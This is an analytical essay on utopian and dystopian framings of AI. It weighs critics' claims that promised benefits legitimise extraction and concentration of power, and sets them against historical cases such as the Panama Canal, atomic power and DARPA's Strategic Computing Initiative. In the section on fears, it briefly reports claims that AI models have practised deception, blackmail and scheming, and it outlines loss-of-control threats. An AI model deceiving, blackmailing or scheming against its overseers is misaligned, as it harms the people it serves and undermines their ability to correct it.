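# Utopian and Dystopian Framings of AI, and How the Hope of Benefits Can Enable Harm

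## What is promised and feared from AI, and why might the promise itself do harm?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, programming or research. Several leading companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions differ, and some have little to do with intelligence. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, points to an agreement in which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its backer Microsoft define AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits.

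People who build and fund AI systems often talk more about the future they expect than about the systems themselves. Utopian framing describes AI mainly by the very good future it may bring, and dystopian framing mainly by a very bad one, such as extinction, tyranny or a rival's victory. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares a clear case of each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, portrays AI as a threat to human survival and wants governments to halt it or regulate it strictly. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen portrays it as a source of growth that nobody should restrain. The comparison also includes the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), whose members treat AI as something people can reshape or refuse, rather than as a threat to the species or a cause for celebration. Critics of utopian framing often hold views closer to DAIR's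 than to MIRI's, so they tend to distrust the warnings as well as the promises.

Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who study how science and politics shape each other, use the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a vision of a desirable future that has taken hold in a society. The vision is shared and publicly performed, and people hope to reach that future through science and technology.

### The promises

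The most common promise is abundance, with AI making most goods and services cheap and plentiful. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that intelligence and energy would become plentiful in the 2030s, and that with both of them, and good governance, "we can theoretically have anything else". He argues that robots will build more robots, data centres will build more data centres, and the price of intelligence will fall towards the price of electricity. He concedes that whole classes of jobs will go, but expects the world to grow rich enough, fast enough, to consider policies it could never afford before.

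Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience in Davos on 22 January 2026 that AI and robotics were "the path to abundance for all". According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he called them the only way to give everyone a very high standard of living, and predicted that robots would outnumber people and produce so much that nobody could think of anything else to ask for. He also warned about ending up in a *Terminator* film.

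In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) makes the promise a moral one. He declares that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and counts deaths that a delayed AI could have prevented as a kind of murder. He rejects the word "utopian", but the manifesto fits the definition above because he calls AI a universal problem solver and expects it to help bring material plenty to everyone.

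The most detailed promise comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at ten to a hundred times human speed. He asks what such a country could do for health, poverty, government and work in its first five to ten years. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a critical study of Amodei's and Altman's essays, highlights one of the boldest projections, that sub-Saharan Africa could reach China's present income per head within a decade.

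Amodei gives reasons that readers can check, at least for biology. He estimates that major discoveries, typically new tools such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, come about once a year and together drive over half of the field's progress. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Amodei infers that researchers mainly lacked insight, and that many more talented minds could make such discoveries ten times as often. He also notes that slow experiments, missing data, chaotic systems, laws, habits, and physical limits would hold back even a genius.

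### The fears

Amodei also published a companion essay on the fears, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in early 2026. The fear that gets the most attention is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims that nobody intended and people can no longer stop them. The worst outcome would be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. MIRI holds that something like this will happen once AI surpasses human intelligence. Amodei rejects that certainty, which he says rests on a vague argument about incentives that people have mistaken for proof. But he describes training a model as closer to growing something than to building it, and reports that models have already practised deception, blackmail and scheming. On that view, a capable system with a strange enough flaw could cause a catastrophe even if the general argument about incentives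 is wrong.

One fear is that whoever controls AI could use it to impose tyranny. Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Autonomous drones and software that reads every message would remove that limit. Amodei worries, in descending order, about the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic states with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own, Anthropic.

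Another fear is mass unemployment. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Farm workers replaced by machines found new jobs in factories, but Amodei argues that AI will also be good at the new jobs, because it matches the general range of human mental abilities. Mass unemployment would do political damage too, by weakening ordinary citizens' influence over their rulers, which comes partly from the economy's need for their labour.

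The remaining fear, that a rival state will win, pushes people in the opposite direction from the fear of losing control. If each generation of AI helps to build the next, a country's small lead may grow until nobody can catch up. Someone who fears this above all will want to go faster or to slow the rival down. Amodei wants to deny China advanced chips so that democracies gain a few years to build more carefully, and he admits a "genuine tension" between taking care and staying ahead.

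### The charge against the promise

Critics say that utopian framing helps to legitimise harm, that is, to make it seem rightful so that people accept it. They are mostly concerned with extraction and concentration of power. Extraction means taking data, labour, land, energy or money from people who get little in return or did not agree. Power becomes concentrated when a few firms, people or states hold a growing share of economic or political control.

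The writer Naomi Klein made the charge within months of ChatGPT's release. Klein (2023), in *AI machines aren't 'hallucinating'. But their makers are*, took the industry's word for a chatbot's false answers and turned it on the executives who expect generative AI to benefit humanity. The benevolent stories, Klein argued, are cover stories for a theft: companies took the recorded knowledge and art of humankind without asking, and now sell products made from it. (A harsher passage on the same theme, which spread widely under Klein's name in 2026, is a fake that an AI system generated. Democracy Now!'s *Digital Doppelgangers* (2026) corrects the programme's own use of it, and in it Klein says that the words resemble things she really had said.)

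Klein later made the argument more precise in an interview that the AI Now Institute published ahead of the India AI Impact Summit of 2026. She said of the companies, "They're using the good things that we want," and gave as examples medical research, better use of renewable energy and the revival of dying languages. Klein accepts that AI can help with all of these. She objects that these uses call for small, carefully kept datasets, while the companies invoke them to justify enormous general-purpose systems and the power plants to run them.

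Amodei disagrees with Klein about the facts. He expects the great medical gains to come from a general system that does everything a biologist does, including inventing methods and directing experiments, and he considers treating AI as a tool for analysing data the most common misconception on the subject. AlphaFold, the protein-structure program whose makers won a Nobel Prize, supports Klein's view because it is a specialised system trained on data that scientists had curated for decades, but one example does not settle the question. If the next important results in medicine come from the big general models, the charge of borrowed justification will be much weaker.

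AI Now criticizes the idea of AGI itself. Its 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, calls AGI "the argument to end all arguments", a goal so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over every other means and even every other end. Earlier enthusiasts for technical fixes had to show how the technology would solve the problem, but AI Now says that AGI's proponents need only assert that everything will change. This is true of much AGI talk. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024), for example, quotes Altman calling the future too bright for anyone to do it justice in writing now, a prediction that includes no mechanism. But the criticism doesn't fit Amodei's pages on biology, which give a mechanism and a list of obstacles.

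### Three different accusations

Klein, AI Now and MIRI can all say that the hope of AI's benefits does harm, and mean quite different things by it. At least three accusations travel under the same words:

- (a) False promise: the good future will not come, and talk of it hides a taking.
- (b) Narrow gains: the good future will come, but the gains will go to a few.
- (c) Shared danger: the good future is possible, and pursuing it exposes everyone to catastrophe.

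Showing that the promise is false requires a record of what AI systems can do, what they have delivered outside the laboratory, and what the companies took and on what terms. That record is little help in judging the accusation that the gains go to only a few people, which depends on ownership, wages, prices and taxes, and becomes more serious as AI improves. Andreessen answers this accusation with an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology keep about 2% of its value and the rest goes to society. Amodei, though he runs an AI company, worries about a concentration of wealth that will "break society", and notes that Musk's fortune, at roughly $700 billion, is already a larger share of the American economy than John D. Rockefeller's was.

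Assessing the accusation of shared danger requires probabilities, because it is partly a matter of expected value, the average of a choice's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A person can believe in every promised cure and still think the gamble is a bad one. Belief in the cures makes the accusation more pressing, since people will take larger risks for larger benefits.

The accusations can also weaken one another. AI that is too weak to help with cancer is unlikely to take over the world, so critics who dismiss the promised benefits usually dismiss the extinction warnings too. AI Now dismisses both, and says that both make flawed systems look all-powerful.

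The evidence has changed since 2025, and the doubts the AI Now Institute raised that year are out of date. The institute relied on a survey of nearly five hundred AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The institute also wrote that no profitable uses of AI existed or were on the horizon. By early 2026, Amodei reported that models were making progress on unsolved problems in mathematics and that some of the strongest engineers around him had given nearly all their coding to AI. The systems have advanced far beyond that since.

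This weakens the false-promise accusation much more than the other two, but does not refute it. A model that proves theorems has not yet cured anyone, and taking someone's work without consent is still taking it, however good the product is. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (November 2026) still classes an AGI that solves climate change and cures all disease among "speculative fantasies". But its remedies are antitrust law and protection for workers and consumers, which would matter more if the fantasies came true. Similarly, AI Now wrote in 2025 that its case against the industry's power holds "whether or not the technology even works well".

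A sincere speaker can still be open to all three accusations at once, because whether a promise legitimises something depends on its listeners. Amodei wrote in 2024 that companies praising the benefits of AI can come off like propagandists, and gave this as a reason for Anthropic's relative silence about them. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Even if all of this is as sincere as it looks, the benefits could fail to arrive on anything like the promised schedule. Anthropic's valuation grew more than sixfold in a year, so its owners are among the few who might take most of the gains. Amodei also puts a real probability on catastrophe from AI, which Anthropic is helping to build on the ground that others would build it nearly as fast. Klein's article allows for sincerity, since its standfirst says that the executives are "kidding themselves", which implies that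 they believe their own claims.

### From hope to harm

How would a hope do the damage? Critics seldom lay out the whole chain, but their arguments supply five links.

1. The vision attracts money and permission. AI Now describes AGI as central to the companies' pitch to investors, and the US government as "chief enabler" of the race towards it.
2. It makes present costs look small. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, has waved away AI's climate costs on the ground that AI has the best chance of solving the climate problem.
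3. It postpones the question of who gains. Altman's proposed order is to make AI reliably do what people want, and only "then" to spread access to it.
4. It makes the builder look indispensable. Rogelberg (2026), in *Elon Musk makes the case for why his $2.2 trillion tech empire*, reports Musk's Davos talk as a case that those companies are the only way to save humanity.
5. It pushes alternatives out of view. The world's poor appear in Altman's and Amodei's essays as the great beneficiaries, *The Compulsory Imaginary* observes, but have no part in deciding what AGI should be or which risks are acceptable.

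The third link is weaker than it looks, because the builders do sometimes raise the question of who gains. Musk answered it twice at Davos by saying that AI companies will seek as many customers as they can, so the benefits will spread. His answer covers who gets to use AI but not who owns it. In April 2026 OpenAI went further and published a 13-page paper that proposed rethinking everything from the tax system to the length of the working day. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that critics called the ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". So a company can face the same charge whether it ignores the distribution of benefits or raises it. It is unclear what conduct the critics would count in a company's favour, though they presumably want binding rules now instead of proposals about the future.

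A larger gap in the evidence is that the five links are claims about audiences, but most of the support for them comes from studying speakers. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) analyses a passage that presents AI as the summit of thousands of years of human progress, and concludes that combining utopia with inevitability serves to justify immense investment. A close reading can show that a text invites people to see such investment as justified, but not that any investor, official or voter did so because of the text, which is harder to establish.

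Profit is the obvious rival explanation. Amodei says that AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilisation can hardly restrain it, and the prize he means is money, trillions of dollars a year. If that is right, restraint would be failing even if nobody had ever talked about curing cancer. Profit and the hope of benefits overlap as explanations, since an investor's expected profit is also a belief about the future. They differ when a company needs consent from people who hold no shares, such as the neighbours of a new data centre or the writers whose books went into the training data. Those people will not see the profits, so to win their willing consent the company has to offer them something else, which is the promise of a better world.

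Hope might also help prevent harm. Amodei says he describes a good future because fear alone will not move people to confront the dangers, and they need something to fight for. AI Now partly agrees. It grants that the hype draws on a real and widespread wish for a future without endless war, pandemics and financial crises, and calls that a goal to unite around, but it objects to tying the wish to AI.

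## What happened when earlier technologies came with promises of a better world?

Unlike most promises about AI, those once made about canals, reactors and computer networks are old enough to check. Records sometimes survive of who believed the earlier promises, what they gave up and what they got in return. Critics of AI mostly lack this kind of evidence about the people who hear promises about AI.

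In *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) review a thousand years of this history and argue that new technology does not by itself make most people richer. In their account, a technology can usually develop in several directions, and the people who can persuade others to share their vision choose which one. Some ideas spread well because they are simple, come with a good story and have prestigious supporters. Some people also set the agenda by deciding which options others get to consider. Listeners cannot weigh every option, so they copy people who have succeeded before. In one experiment they describe, children who watched an adult get a toy out of a puzzle box copied a pointless step, although they knew it was silly.

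Persuasion matters more because the gains from new technology don't spread automatically. Acemoglu and Johnson use the term "productivity bandwagon" for the common assumption that better machines raise workers' productivity and, with it, their wages. They say this happens only if the technology gives workers new tasks instead of merely replacing them, and if workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains. American car workers had both new tasks and bargaining power in the first half of the twentieth century, when electrified factories raised each worker's output and unions grew strong. Enslaved people in the American South had neither, and the cotton gin made their owners richer and slavery harsher. Acemoglu (2025), in *Nobel Lecture*, puts the idea more formally, as a frontier of the ways a society could distribute its resources. People can divide the output of existing technology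 differently or choose a different technology.

### Suez and Panama

Acemoglu and Johnson's main example of persuasion is Ferdinand de Lesseps, a French diplomat with no engineering training who organised the building of the Suez Canal and then tried to build another canal in Panama. He took his ideas from the followers of Henri de Saint-Simon, a social reformer who expected science and industry to bring prosperity to the whole world. Lesseps liked to say that "men of genius always arise", meaning that someone would find a technical solution once a problem became pressing enough.

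Ferdinand de Lesseps began the Suez Canal with forced labour. From 1861 the Egyptian government sent peasants to dig for less than half the market wage, with about 60,000 of them working or travelling at any one time. An arbitration in 1864 allowed Egypt to withdraw them, but it had to compensate the canal company. Two French engineers then built dredging machines that did about three quarters of the main excavation. The canal opened in 1869, and by 1880 its shares had more than quadrupled in value, but Egypt did much worse. Its ruler had spent more than a year's state revenue on the shares that nobody else wanted, and in 1875 the British government took advantage of Egypt's financial distress to buy a large stake.

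The promise came true, but few people benefited. The sceptics also deserve some criticism. British governments were right about the forced labour, but they spent years obstructing a canal that worked, largely to protect British trade.

Success at Suez made Lesseps hard to contradict. In May 1879 he convened an international congress in Paris to choose a canal route across Central America, but he had already settled on a sea-level canal through Panama, without locks. Adolphe Godin de Lépinay, the only French engineer there who had worked in the tropics, proposed damming the rivers to make lakes about 80 feet above the sea and lifting ships to them through locks. He also warned that malaria and yellow fever could make a long project catastrophic for the workers, as Linda Hall Library's *Adolphe Godin de Lépinay* (2023) recounts. The Americans eventually built a canal very like the one he proposed.

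The delegates approved the sea-level plan by 74 votes to 8. According to the Panama Canal Authority's *The French Canal Construction*, only 19 of the 74 in favour were engineers, only one of those engineers had ever been to Central America, and none of the five delegates from the French Society of Engineers voted for the plan. Many of the people best able to judge the plan declined to support it, and Lesseps won over the rest with a confident speech and his record at Suez.

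The congress had expected the canal to cost about 1.2 billion francs. A technical commission spent a few weeks in Panama and reduced this to 847 million, and Lesseps reduced it again, to about 650 million, on the boat to the United States. He then asked the public for 300 million. More than 100,000 people applied for shares, and 80,000 investors bought between one and five each. The commission also underestimated the digging, which it put at 75 million cubic metres. The French removed at least 50 million and the Americans later removed another 259 million, and the canal was still far above sea level.

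Acemoglu and Johnson list the warnings that Lesseps dismissed. Workers began dying of yellow fever in the summer of 1881, and in October he was still denying that there was an epidemic. The general contractor withdrew in 1882. In 1886 three experts, two of whom worked for his company, independently concluded that a sea-level canal was infeasible, but he did not accept locks until October 1887. By the end of 1888 the company could not raise enough money to continue. Investors had put in around a billion francs. An estimated 22,000 workers had died, about 5,000 of them French and most of the others West Indian. The true number is uncertain, partly because sick workers avoided the hospitals, where patients often caught yellow fever or malaria.

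The vision may explain only part of this. The company also bought persuasion, spending more than 1.5 million francs on favourable press coverage for its first share issue, and a court later convicted Lesseps's son Charles of bribery. Acemoglu and Johnson may also overstate how avoidable the deaths were. They think that precautions familiar to European armies would have cut the death rate by an order of magnitude, but nobody yet knew that mosquitoes carried the diseases. Hospital staff stood the legs of the beds in pans of water to keep insects off the patients, and mosquitoes bred in the pans. Lesseps could not have known the cause, but he knew the place was deadly because people kept telling him so.

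The American project of 1904 makes a better test possible than the French disaster alone, because the Americans worked on the same isthmus and began with nearly the same equipment. They also began badly, with a yellow fever epidemic. But politicians in Washington replaced the project's leaders, and the new leaders cleared the mosquitoes' breeding grounds and built locks. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the Americans' success to the absence of an overconfident vision, though knowing about mosquitoes must have helped a great deal too. Technology enthusiasts also fault Lesseps. The Roots of Progress, a blog about the history of technological progress, blames the French failure on "sentiment and blind faith" and on the wrong kind of canal.

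### Atomic power, the internet and an earlier bet on AI

In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told an audience of science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". He also predicted an end to great famines and much longer lives. When reporters asked him a few days later about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors, he repeated the prediction and said he hoped to live to see it. Defenders of the nuclear industry often say that Strauss meant fusion, then a secret programme, but *Too Cheap to Meter*, a history of the phrase by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, finds no evidence for that in his papers.

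Congress gave the young industry remarkable favours. It let private companies own reactors, capped what they would have to pay after an accident, and until the mid-1970s left a single agency to both promote and regulate atomic power. It is hard to credit the slogan for any of this. The law that opened the industry to private companies took effect before Strauss spoke. Power companies disliked the phrase, because fuel makes up only a small part of an electricity bill, and the trade journal *Electrical World* called it a "delusion". A former member of the commission thought nobody had taken it very seriously. Wider hopes for the peaceful atom and rivalry with the Soviet Union probably did much more to win these favours. Nuclear power still brought benefits. Terzic (2018), in *Is power ever too cheap to meter?*, grants that the promise went unfulfilled but points to decades of safe, carbon-free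 electricity from more than 100 American power stations.

Enthusiasts for the early internet promised that it would free anyone to publish, trade and organise without asking permission. In *The Californian Ideology*, the British media scholars Barbrook and Cameron (1995) described this outlook as a strange mixture of hippie individualism and free-market economics. Technological determinism, the belief that technology drives society in a direction that politics cannot change, held the mixture together. On this view, governments only had to get out of the way, because networks were going to free everyone anyway. Barbrook and Cameron objected that the believers had forgotten how much public money had gone into the technology.

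The US government did largely leave the internet to private companies. It handed them the internet's backbone in 1995. The next year Congress shielded websites from liability for most of what their users post, and in 1997 the White House made private leadership its official policy for online commerce. Billions of people can now publish and learn almost for free, as the enthusiasts predicted, but a few companies own most of the platforms they use and make money by tracking their users. Schneider (2025), in *Thirty Years On, the Californian Ideology Is Alive and Well*, sees the same alliance in the Republican leader Newt Gingrich's appearance on the cover of *Wired* in August 1995 and in the technology executives lined up behind Donald Trump at his 2025 inauguration.

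Silicon Valley's boosters dismissed Barbrook and Cameron's essay "The Californian Ideology" as the work of "looney lefties", according to the publisher of its later reissue, *The Internet Revolution*, who considers the essay vindicated. The essay predicted the concentration of power well, but it is less clear whether the ideology caused deregulation. Congress had already deregulated airlines and trucking without anyone expecting a utopia, so the talk of freedom may only have made a policy that was coming anyway sound more appealing.

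The closest precedent for today's promises about AI is the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent over a billion dollars from 1983 to 1993. It aimed to build general machine intelligence within about ten years. *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (Salisbury, 2020) describes how fear helped win support for it. Japan had announced its own AI programme, and American politicians worried about losing their lead in technology.

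The pitch to Congress also needed a concrete promise. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* shows how DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, supplied one. Robert Kahn, the computer scientist behind the programme, wanted to build better chips and software and see what uses emerged. He thought it foolish to promise particular products from uncertain research. Cooper thought no politician would pay for that, so he built the pitch around a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for planning battles. In a 1988 test, the pilot's assistant could handle a stuck fuel valve and suggest evasive action, but it needed 180 minutes to work through a 30-minute flight. The Air Force was pleased with it, yet the project was never completed. Speech recognition did better. By 1987, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had a system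 that recognised 1,000 words in real time with over 90% accuracy.

The AI Now Institute cites the programme as a warning about AGI. It calls the failure "universally acknowledged" and points out that the planners of the 1980s, like AI companies now, relied on scaling up computing power and data. Salisbury's own verdict on the AI goals is softer, "at best" mixed, and Gwern, in *ARPA and SCI*, suggests that many of them were attempted too early. The lesson about scale has held up poorly. More computing power did not produce general systems in the 1980s, but vastly more of it, along with better methods and far more data, has since produced models that write software and prove theorems. A promise can therefore fail on its original schedule and still come true forty years later, though taxpayers had paid for results within ten years.

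Those taxpayers lost money that might have bought other things. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, notes that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web in the same period with almost no funding, and wonders what DARPA could have done for networking. But the damage was small compared with Panama. Congress had insisted on stated goals and milestones, so people could see when the work fell behind. In 1985 a new manager, Saul Amarel, decided that the aim of general AI had been too ambitious from the start and narrowed it. Nobody in a similar position was willing to tell Lesseps's shareholders in time that his plan was too ambitious.

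### Electricity on American farms

In the mid-1930s only about one American farm in ten had mains electricity, compared with nearly nine in ten homes in towns. Reformers promised that electric power would lighten farm work and modernise rural life. Private utilities replied that farms were too far apart to serve at a profit. In 1935 the federal government created the Rural Electrification Administration to lend money for power lines, and by the mid-1950s more than nine farms in ten had electricity. *Flip the Switch* (2015), by the economists Carl Kitchens and Price Fishback, followed counties through the 1930s and found that the loans raised crop output and productivity but had much less effect on the rest of the local economy.

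Most of the borrowers were cooperatives. Farmers paid a small fee to join and elected the board, so the customers owned the lines and did not have to persuade anyone else to share the gains. The cooperatives repaid long-term, low-interest government loans from their members' bills, so they did not need to attract investors with talk of spectacular returns. Federal officials approved the plans and pressed the cooperatives to serve whole districts, including farms that a private company would have skipped.

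All of that differs from Panama, but so does the technology. City dwellers had used electricity for half a century by then, and a farmer could see the lights from the next town. Nobody was relying on an invention that did not yet exist. It is therefore unclear from this case whether the hope was safe because the institutions were good or because the promise was easy to keep. Public ownership also did not protect everyone. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that brought cheap power to part of the rural South in the same years, moved about 15,000 families off their land to make room for its reservoirs.

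### Why similar promises keep returning

People had hoped electricity would do much more than light barns. In *The Mythos of the Electronic Revolution*, the communication scholars Carey and Quirk (1970) traced a long line of writers who expected first electricity and then electronics to undo the damage of the factory age. These writers believed power would spread out from the big cities, communities would revive and people would live in balance with nature. Carey and Quirk thought this belief was closer to religion than to forecasting, and that the real systems tended to centralise control. The farm cooperatives are at least a partial exception to that tendency.

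In the 1980s the political theorist Langdon Winner coined the word "mythinformation" for the faith that computers and easy access to information will automatically make the world better and more democratic. Winner identified four assumptions behind this faith: that people lack information, that information is knowledge, that knowledge is power, and that wider access to information therefore makes power more equal. Each assumption can fail. For example, a tenant who has read every housing law still needs a lawyer, or a vote that counts, to use that knowledge. Winner expected large corporations, government agencies and armies to gain most from computers, because they could afford the most computing and already had the means to act on what they learned.

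Vincent Mosco, a sociologist of communication, wrote *The Digital Sublime* (2004) after the dot-com crash. People had said that cyberspace would end history, geography and politics as anyone knew them, and Mosco showed that earlier generations had said similar things about the telegraph, electric light and radio. He saw these myths as more than lies because they let people imagine rising above ordinary life. He also observed that a technology changes society most after the excitement has faded and people have stopped noticing it, so the years of hype are a poor time to judge what it will do.

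These scholars explain why such promises sound convincing, but they do not measure how many decisions the promises changed. A history of premature predictions is also limited evidence about the next one, as the Strategic Computing Initiative shows. Winner was writing about machines that give people information, whereas AI companies promise machines that do the work themselves. His point about who can afford the most computing applies very well to that promise, although his four assumptions fit it poorly.

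### Did the critics pick the failures?

Vaccines, antibiotics and clean water also came with high hopes, and they fulfilled them. *Power and Progress*, with its focus on cases such as Panama and the cotton gin, can give these successes too little attention. Noah Smith's *Book review* in Noahpinion called it "a sum of all technological fears". *Power and Progress Is a Wrongheaded Critique of Tech Progress*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, opens with the reviewer's remark that the piece was written without a secretary or typist. Most people who write would not give up their word processors, even though the technology eliminated typing jobs. The economist Paul Seabright argued in the TLS (2024) that people can diagnose a technology's effects after it arrives but find it hard to predict them, so steering technology towards good ends requires knowledge that perhaps nobody has.

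Acemoglu and Johnson acknowledge that even poor people in Western countries live far better than their ancestors did, and that technology is a vital part of the reason. But they argue that prosperity spread "because, and only when" people used unions, elections and labour laws to push technology and its rewards away from a narrow elite. They say the early British textile factories did not raise workers' incomes for almost a hundred years.

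The British figures support their claim about the delay more clearly than their claim about its cause. The economic historian Robert Allen, in *Engels' Pause* (2009), estimated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%. After that, wages grew faster than output. Allen's pause is shorter than a century, but most of the people who worked through it died before it ended. He attributes its end mainly to the accumulation of capital, which eventually caught up with the new machines and raised the demand for labour. If Allen is right, "only when" is too strong, because some of the gains would have reached workers without a fight, though decades late.

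These cases cannot show how often hope leads to harm. That would require selecting technologies by what people promised at the start, without knowing how they turned out, and then counting how many led to harm. But a single case can disprove a general rule. Panama shows that a sincere promoter with a record of success is not always safe to follow, and the farm cooperatives show that a promise of general benefit is not always a cover for taking something.

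The canals allow a slightly better comparison because some things stayed the same. Lesseps brought the same hope to Suez and Panama, so hope alone cannot explain why only Panama ended in disaster. In Panama, the French and the Americans dug through the same mountains, and both made serious early mistakes. But American officials could dismiss the people in charge and change the design, and they did both while the project could still be saved.

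## How do AI leaders' visions of the future give their companies authority?

Most of the people who voted for Lesseps's Panama Canal plan in 1879 couldn't assess it themselves, so they relied on his record of building Suez. Readers of predictions about AI are in a similar position. Few can tell what next year's systems will do, but the executives making the predictions have often seen early versions, so it is reasonable to give their forecasts some extra weight. It becomes a problem when readers extend that trust from what the machines will be able to do to how everyone should live with them, or to who should be in charge.

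### How a picture of the future acts on the present

Jasanoff and Kim developed their idea of the sociotechnical imaginary by comparing countries. South Korea's government, for instance, made nuclear energy part of its picture of a developed nation. *The Compulsory Imaginary*, by Emilio Barkett of Columbia University, applies the idea to companies. Such a vision contains both a forecast and a judgement about how people ought to live. Someone with an institution behind them has to perform it in public, because the same words from an anonymous blogger would not carry that weight. Once enough people share the vision, they stop seeing the choices it rests on. Barkett worries most about accountability, since voters can remove a government whose picture of the future they dislike but have no such power over OpenAI or Anthropic.

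Researchers in a neighbouring field, the sociology of expectations, study promises that help to fulfil themselves. Mads Borup, Harro van Lente and others examine how a promising technology attracts the money, skilled staff and official goodwill that make it more likely to succeed. In 1965, for example, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, made the prediction now known as Moore's law, that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a steady rate. Chipmakers and their suppliers came to plan around that rate for fear of falling behind their rivals, which helped keep the prediction true for decades.

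In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) describes something similar at OpenAI. He admits that it looks weird to buy huge amounts of computing power while revenue is relatively small, and explains the purchases by a "fundamental belief in a future of universal prosperity". If investors and suppliers share the belief, OpenAI gets the computers it needs to produce better models, which in turn make the belief more reasonable. This loop makes powerful AI more likely, but does nothing to make the prosperity universal.

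Stephen Hilgartner, who studies science and society, coined the term "vanguard vision" for a future described by the people closest to a technology. These people claim to know which futures are possible and which are desirable. Their expertise supports the first claim much better than the second. An engineer may know roughly when a model will be able to do an accountant's job, but has no special knowledge of what accountants should then live on.

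### Four moves in two essays

Barkett looks for this kind of authority in two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Altman's is about a thousand words long and very confident in tone, while Amodei's is roughly ten times as long and full of qualifications. Barkett argues that both nevertheless rely on the same four moves: disclaiming the prophet's role while playing it, presenting AGI as inevitable, admitting risks without letting them change the conclusion, and making the company seem indispensable. He does not accuse either man of bad faith. He thinks anyone running such a company would be tempted to write this way.

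The disclaimer is clearest in Amodei, who opens by explaining why he usually says little about AI's benefits. He worries about sounding like propaganda and thinks that spending too much time promoting one's own business is bad for the soul. He also dislikes AI leaders who talk like "a prophet leading their people to salvation", and he wants to avoid science fiction. He then describes the defeat of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan, calls this future "a thing of transcendent beauty", and builds his closing argument on a science-fiction novel by Iain M. Banks, which he admits in a footnote breaks his own rule. Barkett argues that the disclaimers make the prophecy more persuasive because they present its author as a reasonable man who has already seen through prophets.

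Altman does not disclaim the role of prophet, at least in the passage that Barkett chooses. He admits there that AI "will not be an entirely positive story" but writes that the upside is tremendous. The best evidence for this move therefore comes from Amodei alone, which is awkward for a study whose main finding is that both men make it.

Both essays present AI as inevitable. Altman places the Intelligence Age after the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age. He sums up the research behind it as "deep learning worked". As Barkett points out, the phrase leaves out everyone who chose to fund this research instead of something else. People who want AI built differently, or more slowly, then seem to be opposing the course of history rather than a company.

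Barkett's case against Amodei relies on the last pages of Amodei's essay, where he writes that humanity was already heading towards democracy and the rule of law and that AI can get it there sooner. Barkett takes this to mean that opposing AI is close to a moral error. But Amodei also writes that he sees "no strong reason" to believe AI will favour democracy and peace, and that the triumph of liberal democracy is perhaps not even likely. Barkett also treats Amodei's phrase "eternal 1991" as a forecast of permanent victory. Amodei uses it for a world in which democracies keep the upper hand they gained when the Soviet Union fell, an outcome he makes dependent on a long series of conditions.

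Other passages in Amodei's writing support Barkett's point better. Near the start of the same essay, Amodei says that the basic development of AI and many of its benefits seem inevitable, unless the risks derail everything. He goes further in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he says AI probably became inevitable when humanity invented the transistor, or arguably when it learned to control fire, and calls the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing it "fundamentally untenable". His reasons are that the recipe is simple, the rewards are enormous, and authoritarian states would carry on if democracies stopped. Readers can dispute those reasons, so the claim is more than a rhetorical trick. But readers who accept them will stop asking whether anyone should build such systems and ask only who should.

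Admissions of risk are harder to judge, because careful writers also make them. Altman's treatment of jobs fits Barkett's description well. Altman concedes that work will change, but says he isn't afraid that people will run out of things to do, and notes that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter. To tell such a concession from ordinary hedging, Barkett sensibly asks whether it narrows the author's later claims or opens up real alternatives. He says Amodei's opening caveats do neither.

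The rest of Amodei's essay does better on that test than Barkett acknowledges. Amodei is most confident about biology and less so about poverty, where he calls very fast growth in poor countries "a dream scenario, not what happens by default". He is less confident still about government, where he says some of his ideas may be unrealistically utopian. He also rejects the idea that a superior intelligence would transform the world within days. These qualifications narrow his claims, but they don't lead him to ask whether Anthropic should be building the systems at all. Barkett is right about that one conclusion, which is the one that matters most to people who fear a catastrophe.

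As for indispensability, Barkett notes that neither essay discusses competitors, revenue or investors, and that "we" shifts between meaning humanity and meaning the company. Altman comes closest to arguing openly that OpenAI is indispensable. Heise's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"* reports his warning that if computing power does not become cheap and plentiful, AI could become a tool for the rich and wars could break out over it. His solution is to build more chips and power plants, which OpenAI needs anyway.

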